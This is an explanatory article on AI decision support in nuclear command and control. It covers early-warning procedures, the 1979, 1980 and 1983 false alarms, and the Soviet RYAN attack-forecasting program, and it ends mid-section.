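# AI Decision Support in Nuclear Command: Situational Awareness, Anomaly Detection and Response Options

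## How nuclear warning and decision work

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which leaders control nuclear forces. Computers have been part of it since the 1950s, when SAGE, an American air-defence network, linked early warning to the centres that directed interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. They are used mostly for decision support, in which software gathers, analyses or presents information, or proposes options, and a person decides. Nuclear-armed states are now considering how much of this work to give to modern artificial intelligence. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people keeping the authority (quoted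 in Hays, 2026, *On the Precipice*).

American NC3 has to meet two competing demands. Crews must always be able to carry out a nuclear strike the president orders, even during an attack, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without the president's authority. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the present system as a "patchwork" that grew over decades, and nobody designed it as a whole to meet these demands. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) repeats an estimate that it contains 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The primer also cites the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that sustaining and modernising NC3 will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

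The official account, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, names five functions, which Cortino and Murphy spell out:

1. Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information about friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, field commanders, intelligence and open sources.
2. Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons and other forces.
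3. Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons.
4. Force direction: carrying out decisions to use, stop using or disable weapons, and preventing any unauthorised use.
5. Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces so that they stay ready.

Decision support belongs mostly to the first three. Other nuclear-armed states have to do the same things, but with rather different systems. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, contrast the vast Cold War systems of the United States and Russia, each under a single decision-maker, with China's simpler and newer one. They describe the arrangements in India and Pakistan as centralised, with councils under the prime minister overseeing the weapons. Outsiders can follow the American sequence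 in the most detail.

### From satellite to president

Satellites would be the first to detect an attack on North America by an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a land-based missile that can reach another continent. The United States began deploying the Space-Based Infrared System in 2011, and its satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. They detect the missile best during its boost phase, while the engines burn. The missile then coasts, and ground radars track it. Cortino and Murphy list radar sites in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom.

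Reports from both kinds of sensor flow into the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way. Strategic warning properly means signs that come before any launch, though some writers also use the term for launch detection. An earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) places the centre of the system at the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a bunker in Colorado.

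The Department of Defense divides the system's work into four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report events. In correlation, staff and computers combine those reports with intelligence on anything that might be hostile. In warning, automated displays show the event, and officers hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to confirm that it is valid. Assessment is the judgment of how likely it is that an attack on North America or an ally is in progress. For North America, this judgment depends on the sensor data and on the confidence placed in them by the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command for the continent's air and missile warning. The commander of Strategic Command validates missile warnings for other areas.

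The assessment goes over an emergency conference line to the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers brief the president on the chances that nuclear weapons would achieve the country's objectives, and on the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them. If there is time, the president may consult allies. Only the president can authorise a strike. Command posts would then send an encrypted order, called the emergency action message, to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The main post is the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Strategic Command has another in Nebraska, and command aircraft can take over if an attack destroys the fixed centres.

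### How many minutes there are

The Soviet Union's first ICBM, in 1957, could reach the continental United States in less than thirty minutes, according to Cortino and Murphy. Land-based missiles still usually take about that long, since the distances have not changed.

A submarine can come closer, and so leave less time. Hays traces the American PAVE PAWS radars, of the late 1970s and early 1980s, to the fear of missiles from Soviet submarines off the coasts. A textbook calculation gives an idea of the time involved. Leave out the air, the curvature of the Earth and the minutes of powered flight. A missile that covers a distance R with the least energy then leaves the ground at 45 degrees and flies for a time

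t = √(2R/g),

where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a submarine 2,000 kilometres from its target this comes to about 640 seconds, a little under eleven minutes. The Earth's curvature adds roughly a minute, and a flatter, faster path would take some off. This is an estimate from physics and has no official standing, but it is hard to see how the true figure for that distance could be very different.

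The president has only some of these minutes to decide. Detection, radar tracking, calls to the sensor sites, the assessment and convening the conference all take time before the decision, and the order then needs time to reach the launch crews.

A president might want to decide inside that window, rather than wait to see what lands, largely because the missile silos cannot move and an attacker knows where they are. *Launch on warning* is a policy of retaliating on the evidence of warning systems, before any enemy weapon has exploded. American officials more often speak of *launch under attack*, which usually means launching once the evidence shows that an attack is in progress but before the warheads destroy the missiles in their silos. Writers distinguish the two terms differently.

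The planners' own arithmetic shows where the pressure comes from. The Department of Defense computes the damage to expect from a weapon as

damage expectancy = reliability × prelaunch survivability × probability of penetrating defences × probability of damage.

Prelaunch survivability is the chance that the weapon survives an enemy strike. If the other three terms are each given an invented value of 0.9, a missile that leaves its silo before the attack arrives has a survivability of 1 and a damage expectancy of 0.73. If only one silo in ten would survive the attack, waiting lowers the damage expectancy to 0.07. Submarines at sea are much harder to find, so their survivability hardly depends on how quickly the president acts, which is the main argument for waiting. But missiles are useless if the launch order cannot reach them. Command posts and communication links are also targets, and Cortino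 and Murphy report that experts often question how many of the links would survive. Software that helps a president decide faster therefore addresses a real military concern, but it also makes it easier to act on a false warning.

### Dual phenomenology

False warnings of attack occurred in 1979, 1980 and 1983, among other years. The standard protection is *dual phenomenology*, the practice of confirming an attack with two types of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight on a cloud might set off an infrared sensor, but it would not return a radar echo.

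Requiring two sensors to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a nonexistent missile on a given day, and their errors are independent, the chance that both do so on the same day is one in a million. The errors may not be independent, however, because even sensors with nothing else in common send their data to the same centre, where a computer fault can make it look as if both had seen something. Requiring agreement also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor independently catches 95 per cent of real launches, both will catch the same launch only about 90 per cent of the time. Confirmation also takes longer, because a radar cannot confirm a missile until the missile has climbed into the radar's view.

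It is unclear how strictly the United States requires a second sensor to confirm an attack. Saltini and colleagues write that the system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. The Department of Defense describes the requirement less strictly, saying that two sources "help clarify the operational situation" and make an assessment as credible as possible. Under that wording, the second sensor aids the commander's judgement, and the commander might still report an attack that only one sensor had detected. Such a case could arise to the south, where Hays points out that the closing of radars in Texas and Georgia has left a gap in coverage. A satellite could detect a launch there without an early-warning radar in position to confirm it.

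### Four jobs for software

Software can help at four points in this sequence. It can combine data from several sensors into one estimate of what is there (sensor fusion). It can flag anomalies, which are data that don't fit the pattern of normal activity. It can forecast what will happen next. It can also propose response options, including waiting, seeking confirmation and any kind of strike.

Much of this process is already automated. According to Saltini and colleagues, algorithms in the attack-assessment system merge the raw feeds and characterise the threat, other programs track the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units, and decision-assistance software in the command centres shows leaders their options and the consequences. Once a person has decided, another program composes the authenticated order. The claim about attack assessment fits the official account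 if it refers only to the calculation, since the NORAD commander judges whether to believe the result. The evidence for the decision-assistance software is weaker. Saltini and colleagues cite a Pentagon page on physical security for it, so outsiders know little about what such displays contain or how much they are used.

For each of the four jobs there is also a more ambitious version, and this is where most of the proposals for AI lie. In fusion, Hays describes sensors that now share their tracks through carefully managed links and handoffs. He looks forward to an architecture in which AI would divide the tracking among them as events unfold and keep coverage going under attack or deception. He expects earlier detection and fewer false alarms from it, but these are hopes for a future design. (NORAD's Pathfinder, which merges feeds from several hundred sensors, is a separate and better documented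 case.)

Existing systems detect anomalies using set thresholds, generating an alert if a heat signature is strong enough or a track looks enough like a ballistic trajectory. Saltini and colleagues see potential for AI to separate normal activity from threats by finding patterns in the data over time. Such a detector could notice anomalies that no engineer had thought to specify. It could also misread something harmless but new, such as a new type of space rocket, especially in a crisis, when many things are unusual at once.

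"Forecasting" covers two very different tasks. The first begins when sensors detect a launch, and software immediately computes each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time remaining. This calculation uses the laws of motion, so it is accurate if the tracking data are accurate. The second task is predicting whether a government is about to attack, which depends on its leader's intentions, and no physical law links those to observable signs. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, suggest that predictive analytics could draw early warning from weapons deployments and the disposition of forces, and they cite scholars who would add troop movements and supply lines.

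Planners do most of the work on response options long before any crisis. They choose targets, match weapons to them and calculate the expected damage, and commanders can use simulation tools to test "what-if" cases. The proposal is for AI to generate, compare and reorder strike options continuously as new intelligence comes in. Saltini and colleagues find support for this in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of American policy, which lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of NC3. That phrase is weak support for using AI, because people can also adapt plans with conventional software.

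### Rules, learning and language

The term "AI in nuclear command" covers very different kinds of programs. *Rule-based software* follows conditions that people have written. For example, it might raise an alert if the heat exceeds a set value and the track has a certain shape. According to Mishra and Reiner, missile early warning relies on such software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. Expert systems, which use rules to apply stored specialist knowledge, are also of this type.

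In *machine learning*, engineers supply examples, such as correctly labelled radar tracks, and an algorithm adjusts a program's internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Deep learning does this with networks of many layers and has greatly improved the recognition of images, speech and signals. The finished program may contain millions of these numbers but no rule that an officer could read.

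*Large language models* are machine-learning systems trained on enormous quantities of text. They generate an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text before it, and can summarise reports, answer questions and draft courses of action on almost any subject. They are harder to test than a classifier that only sorts radar tracks, because nobody can list every question staff might ask them.

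These differences make some familiar statements misleading, such as the claim that nuclear forces have used AI for decades. The claim is true if "AI" includes rule-based software, but it does not show that anyone has experience of trusting a language model in a warning centre.

Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. They cite a software company's blog, which is poor evidence for what nuclear planners think, but the official requirements are consistent with this claim. The Department of Defense refers to "rigorously tested and certified" warning systems and to turning its general requirements for NC3 into specific criteria that can be measured in exercises and tests. Rule-based software suits these requirements because a tester can check its conditions one by one, and an officer who doubts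 an alert can find out which condition triggered it in the few minutes available.

Another difficulty for machine learning is the lack of real examples, because no country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles. A program meant to recognise such an attack must learn from test launches, space launches and simulations, and its designers cannot be sure that a real attack would resemble them.

Learning systems can be deterministic, as rule-based systems are. A trained network with fixed internal numbers will normally give the same output whenever it gets the same input, but nobody can tell by inspecting it how it will respond to a new input. Language models are less consistent, because most of them select words partly at random, and a small change in the question can alter the answer. Rules can be predictable and still wrong. A rule that leaves something out will fail in the same way every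 time, and rules about missiles go out of date when an adversary builds a new kind. These weaknesses in rules are the best argument for using learning systems in peripheral tasks where an older method can check them, which might include telling a warhead from a decoy.

### Secrecy and inference

Much of NC3 is classified, which affects nearly everything outsiders write about it. Saltini and colleagues say they inferred the functions of several subsystems and "connected the dots" from open literature. Even unclassified descriptions sometimes conflict. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one E-4B, the president's airborne command post, is in the air at all times, whereas the Department of Defense describes an aircraft ready to take off within minutes.

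Claims about AI in nuclear command therefore need to be sorted by the evidence behind them. A use is documented when an official description, a test or an investigation shows the system at work. An announced plan is evidence of what an institution wants, but military software often arrives late or in a different form than planned. An outsider's inference about a secret system is a hypothesis, even if the outsider is well informed, and anyone who repeats it should label it as one.

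Saltini and colleagues expect the next version of a Navy data link, the Network Tactical Common Data Link, to include AI, though they acknowledge that its manufacturer mentions none. They also judge it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 is already under way, partly because the language model developers OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories. They may be right, but those laboratories do research, and a cleared scientist trying out a model at Los Alamos would not show that AI is used in the displays at Cheyenne Mountain.

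## The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The false alarms of the Cold War are an exception to this secrecy. American officials wrote detailed accounts of the 1979 and 1980 alarms, and the government has released many of these accounts. There is much less evidence about the Soviet alarm of 1983, and most of it comes from one officer's recollections.

Four American command posts took part in missile warning at the time: NORAD's in Cheyenne Mountain, the Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and its alternate in Maryland. The Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and land-based missiles. When data looked threatening, the posts conferred by telephone. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate investigation (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference. In a missile display conference,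 duty officers decided whether a report mattered. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and aircraft could prepare to escape. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

From January 1979 to June 1980, the posts held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about possible threats to North America. They also held four threat assessment conferences, but no missile attack conference. A rocket body falling out of orbit caused one of the four, and Soviet training launches from the Kuril Islands caused another. The other two originated in NORAD's own equipment.

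### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the display at NORAD falsely showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, wrote it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and his military assistant William Odom handled it at the White House.

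NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as designed. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false and began the alert procedures for a mass attack, while the Pentagon's operations officer called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the data they received directly from the sensors showed no attack. The infrared satellites were working normally and had reported no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. In less than six minutes the conference judged the warning false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, but it measures the time to NORAD's formal assessment, which may have come after the officers on the call had decided.

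NORAD had already launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces raised their alert. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and no nuclear force had raised its alert. Brown had a motive to reassure Carter, but his account was secret, written within two weeks of the alarm, and addressed to a president who could check it, so it is the better evidence.

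NORAD was testing a new computer system, called 427M, with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live warning display. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was supposed to run on an off-line backup. The National Security Archive rejects newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. Nobody established how the data reached the live display. NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and four months later its commander, General James Hartinger, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

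The new system was so close to the live one partly because NORAD's superiors had refused its request for a separate test computer for lack of funds. According to GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), the new system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and was five years late. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test facility outside the mountain. Until the facility opened in September 1980, NORAD relied on a rule that nobody could connect the test computer without warning everyone concerned.

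The officers needed only to follow procedure to reject this alarm. The satellites and the newest radars sent their data to all four posts, bypassing NORAD's computers, so the officers could compare two screens, as their procedures required. Brown assured Carter that such an incident could not happen again. He was probably right about the test computer, but false attacks appeared on the screens again within seven months.

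### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because an attack would destroy any bombers on the ground.

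The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Soon the display showed land-based missiles as well, and a little later the Pentagon's screens began to show submarine missiles. The Pentagon's duty officer called a missile display conference, and by then, Hart and Goldwater write, people at every post were convinced that the data were wrong. He raised it to a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standing procedure, that step led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and it took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

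The officers rejected the alarm because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different attacks appeared at different posts, which should all have had the same data. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised within two to three minutes that the indications were false.

The cause was a failed 46-cent integrated circuit in a multiplexer, a device that put NORAD's results into message form and sent them to the other posts. NORAD constantly sent test messages to check that the lines were open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The failed chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a message meaning "no missiles" could show 2 or 200. Nobody at NORAD could see the error because NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages.

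Engineers found the fault by running the equipment in the same configuration again. On the afternoon of 6 June the false missile warnings returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. Records conflict about how far this second alarm went. GAO lists it as a threat assessment conference, but Hart and Goldwater do not. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day, puts it below that level. In July Brown reported that the suspect chip would not fail again under test, so the diagnosis was good but not quite certain.

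The night of 3 June 1980 may also be the source of a famous story set in 1979. Robert Gates, a former White House aide and later secretary of defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of some 250 missiles, then of 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Gates blamed an exercise tape, so the National Security Archive's 2012 collection placed the calls in November 1979. The hour fits June 1980 better, and 2,200 looks like a number the faulty chip could have produced. A later National Security Archive collection quotes Odom as saying that he monitored the 3 June conference and found it "eerie". The June date is still an inference, and the figure of 250 does not fit it especially well.

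The repairs dealt with the weakness in the message as well as the chip. NORAD changed the line-check message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning, and installed a display of everything it sent out. Engineers also added an error check to the messages. In a simple error check, the sender adds up the digits and attaches the sum, so a message of 000 carries a 0. If a fault turns the message into 200, the receiver calculates a sum of 2, which doesn't match the attached 0, and rejects the message. NORAD's version, a cyclic redundancy check, uses the remainder from a division and catches many errors that a sum would miss. The check only works if the sender computes it before the message reaches the faulty part. Otherwise the receiver gets a false message with a valid check. NORAD therefore also added programs that followed each message through its preparation and compared what went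 out with what had come in.

The Strategic Air Command also changed its procedure for alerting bombers. Its duty officer had been under orders to alert them on any sign of attack. After the change, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" come close to nuclear war, since many further decisions lay between starting bombers' engines and sending them to targets. GAO (1985) later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two judgments are compatible, because forces can react prematurely without coming close to a launch. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had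 been testing missiles at that moment. He also objects to blaming a chip or a clumsy operator for what he sees as failures of organisational design. The record supports him on this point. The failure of a cheap part was to be expected, but engineers had chosen to send a blank attack warning continuously with too little checking.

### September 1983: Petrov and the satellites

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that monitored the Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren went off, and a large red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). The siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the alert changed to "missile strike". His team was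 "close to panic", he said in an interview published in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

Petrov telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded after 23 minutes, he knew he had been right.

Petrov gave several reasons for his decision over the years. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, the main one was that the United States would have started a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite technology. He told the BBC that other specialists on duty had seen no missiles, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. The strength of the alert also made him suspicious, because a signal had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking and he doubted that one could pass them all in those circumstances. Ground radars later detected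 no missiles either, but when the alarm began it was too early for them to help.

These are memories, some recorded thirty years later, and they do not always agree. In the Los Angeles Times interview, Petrov says he had no time to think about whether he might start a third world war. In an interview with TIME the same year, he says he did not want to be responsible for starting one. But he consistently put the chance that the attack was real at about even. His knowledge of how a war would probably begin gave him reason to doubt it, but he still had to report a malfunction without being sure there was one.

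The usual explanation of the alarm is that sunlight reflected off high clouds just as the satellite, the Sun and an American missile base lined up. TIME reports a six-month investigation. The Soviet repairs are far less well documented than the American ones. The analyst Pavel Podvig, writing for Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), cites a semi-official account in which the minister of defence had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Petrov received a reprimand for mistakes in his logbook.

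### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

By his own account, Petrov telephoned his superiors about the warning, though in the popular version he hid it from them. Podvig's article disputes the popular version's other claim, that Soviet procedure required retaliation as soon as the system detected an attack.

Podvig writes that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically, and that at least three command centres stood above Petrov's (those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff). He is certain that one of them would have recognised the mistake. If none had, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, which would have made the forces ready to retaliate. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and strike back with what survived. In the 1980s they were moving towards launching while an attack was in progress, but even then, by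 Podvig's account, they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil rather than launch on a satellite alarm alone.

Podvig describes what the plans provided for, but nobody can be certain that frightened leaders would have followed them in 1983, when some in Moscow feared an American first strike. Even a preliminary command would have been dangerous, because it would have raised the readiness of the forces during a false alarm. Podvig admits that we "simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the attack or said nothing. Still, the burden of proof lies with those who claim that he alone prevented a war, and they have no evidence that the General Staff was about to launch. A more defensible claim is that Petrov stopped an error early, against his instructions and at some risk to himself, so his superiors did not have to find it with less time left.

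This matters for arguments about AI that rest on his example. Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, made one in the journal *Survival* in 2026, according to a summary by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI. He argues that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess, and that human doubt, fear and caution help keep it stable, even though they look like defects. In his view, AI lacks moral restraint and copes badly with unfamiliar situations, so he would let it analyse intelligence and make systems more reliable but not decide on a launch. However, he adds that an enemy who suspects that retaliation is automatic may be less willing to attack, so AI could strengthen deterrence even as it makes catastrophe more likely.

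Orlando accepts almost all of the popular story of 1983, writing that Petrov did nothing and that his superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch. As evidence that AI cannot handle novelty, he cites the puzzles websites use to block bots and the inability of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to explain its reasoning. These examples are weak support for a claim about AI in general, but his conclusion can hold without them. In all three alarms somebody had to decide whether the machine's report made sense, and in 1983 the written procedure called for the wrong decision. But the American officers in 1979 and 1980 could check the report against good data direct from the sensors, without which their judgment might have been no better than a guess.

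### Would modern anomaly detection have caught the faults?

None of these centres used machine learning, so no record can settle this question. The answers below are analysis, and they depend heavily on which data the detector would have received.

In November 1979, a detector that received only NORAD's processed display data would probably have passed the alarm on with high confidence. The test scenario imitated a Soviet attack, and the displays had the signature of an all-out one, as David Wright notes in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. A program trained on simulated attacks, because there were no real ones to train on, would have found a very close match. If it had also received the raw satellite and radar data, it would have detected that they contradicted the display. A simple rule comparing the number of missiles on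 the display with the number the sensors had reported would also have detected this.

The false data of June 1980 would have been easier to catch, because the missile counts jumped about and differed from one command post to another. But software might have hidden the fault, since many programs fill gaps and smooth out sudden jumps before analysing their data. This could have removed the inconsistencies that helped officers recognise the malfunction, leaving a steady, plausible report of an attack.

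The 1983 alarm is the hardest case, since software had already checked the signal and passed it. If 28 independent checks each let through half of all false signals, about one false signal in 268 million (2²⁸) would pass them all. But if the checks all examine the same bright spot, and sunlight can imitate a missile in every respect they measure, 28 checks would catch few more false signals than one. A modern network might have learned to recognise sunlit clouds, but only if its training data included that angle and season. It might also have flagged five missiles as an unusual first strike, but somebody would still have had to decide what that meant.

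Two other alarms had causes that a search for faulty equipment would miss. On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule, Greenland, reported a missile attack after its signals bounced off the rising Moon. An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and a radar that times echoes from its latest pulse can mistake it for something much nearer. The radar had only just started operating, so a detector trained on its past data would have had few moonrises to learn from. In January 1995 Russian radars tracked a large research rocket launched off Norway. It looked like the opening of an American attack, and President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system, according to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). Because the rocket was real, a second sensor would have confirmed it and made the alarm more convincing.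 The Russians needed information about the purpose of the launch.

Sensor fusion could also weaken the check that worked in 1979 and 1980, when officers rejected the alarms by comparing NORAD's processed picture with the direct feeds. If designers merged everything into one display with a single confidence figure and removed the direct feeds, officers could no longer make that comparison. Filtering out bad data is also risky. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts even after the staff had recognised the June data as false, and they asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data. A detector that had just learned to ignore a malfunctioning line might ignore the attack too.

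## RYAN, a Soviet program to forecast a nuclear attack

The three Cold War alarms came from systems for detecting missiles in flight. During the same years, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was trying to detect a nuclear attack before launch. Its program, RYAN, was named after the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It combined a computer model that scored Soviet strength against that of the United States with a list of warning signs for intelligence officers abroad to look for.

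Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board read hundreds of documents and held more than 75 interviews. The government released the report in 2015 with many passages blacked out, often including the source of a claim. The warning signs are better documented because the Stasi, the East German secret police, worked on them with the KGB, and some Stasi files survived. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, introduces and interprets 233 translated pages of these files for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute.

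### Why the KGB wanted days of warning

Before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could probably give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles. By 1983, new radars and satellites had raised this to about half an hour. NATO then began to deploy the Pershing II, an American missile, in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated that their warning of a first strike on Moscow had fallen to about eight minutes. The missile's range of 1,800 kilometres was too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites, but Warsaw Pact sources put its range at 2,500 kilometres.

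Even half an hour's warning would have saved only part of the Soviet forces. The missiles in silos could be launched within minutes, but no bombers were on alert, and only 15 to 18 per cent of the ballistic missile submarines were normally on patrol or on their way there. The rest needed hours or days to get ready. In February 1983, KGB headquarters estimated that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the attack itself, so an agent who learned of that decision could give Soviet forces far more warning than any radar.

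*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, also traces RYAN to memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. Soviet military writers held that the side that struck first with massed nuclear weapons would have an overwhelming advantage, and Soviet exercises regularly showed Soviet forces striking just before NATO could. According to KGB cables, RYAN was meant to give Soviet forces time to retaliate. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three who interpret the East German files, thinks the program's logic points to a pre-emptive strike instead.

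### A score for the balance of power

The KGB developed its model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The agency had told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without such a model. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. The model measured relative strength, and inferring American intentions from that measurement depended on the analysts' assumption.

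The model's database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model scored Soviet power against American power, which was fixed at 100. Its experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at a score of 60, would have preferred 70, and treated 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the score was 45. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo the results once a month.

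The Board never learned what the individual elements were, and it gives no formula. The simplest one that fits its description is

score = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …),

where s is the Soviet value of a factor, u the American value and w its weight. Suppose there are only two factors, steel and computers, and count American output of each as 1. If the Soviet Union makes 1.2 times as much steel and a tenth as many computers, equal weights give a score of 65, which is safe. If computers have three times the weight of steel, the score is 37.5, below the critical threshold. The numbers are invented, but any score of this kind depends heavily on its weights. The Second World War was a poor guide to them, since steel and labour would matter much less in a war that might be over in an hour.

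If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security. The report also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked within a few weeks, but the censors blacked out its source. The Board found no link between the model and any operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on it. It suspected that the leaders, nearly all trained as engineers, found a numerical score persuasive, but it could not tell how much the model influenced their thinking.

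Other evidence supports the model's existence better than its details. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, also reported a large computer model with numerical weights, but he placed it in the Ministry of Defence. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) describes a visit by the KGB general Lev Shapkin to East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which Markus Wolf headed. Shapkin looked over his hosts' computers and advised them to settle the logic, software and compatibility of their systems first, because in Soviet experience such projects might otherwise never work. His advice suggests that the KGB had trouble with its own computers.

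### What the officers looked for

Yuri Andropov, then chairman of the KGB, announced the collection effort in May 1981. In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its London station seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers had to find out how much blood the blood banks held, watch the places where officials would make nuclear decisions, and monitor the heads of churches and banks. Requirements for the United States included tracking the movement of gold on Wall Street and of valuable jewellery and paintings.

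By November 1984 the KGB had a catalogue of 292 signs in five areas: politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. The signs ranged from orders to deploy nuclear weapons to activity in the White House car park. Officers in the field did not receive the catalogue. According to Wolf, the KGB gave them tasks derived from it, to keep it secret and to avoid stock answers. At headquarters, two people on every shift were to monitor the signs around the clock.

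Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, another of the three interpreters, finds the full catalogue more rational than the short list Gordievsky published. RYAN's observers had, for example, identified the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war. Fischer, however, thinks that many of the signs suited an earlier time, when countries needed weeks to mobilise, and that some, such as stockpiling oil and slaughtering cattle in large numbers, reflected how the Warsaw Pact would have prepared. He found no ranking or numerical weights for the signs, so the 40,000 weighted elements existed only in the model. He also found no rule for how many signs would amount to a warning.

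Shapkin understood one of the difficulties. About a third of American nuclear forces stood at high readiness all the time, so the United States could attack without taking most of the steps in the catalogue. He wanted the list to contain only steps that an attacker could not do without. The absence of such a step would be reassuring, whereas blood drives and full car parks happen in peacetime too. If each of 292 signs has a one per cent chance of appearing in a given month for some innocent reason, and they appear independently, the chance that at least one appears is

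1 − 0.99²⁹² ≈ 0.95.

An office that watched them all would have something to report in nearly every month of peace.

### How reports that nobody believed became evidence

The Board describes a cycle in which RYAN's reports and the leaders' fears fed each other. In London it worked like this:

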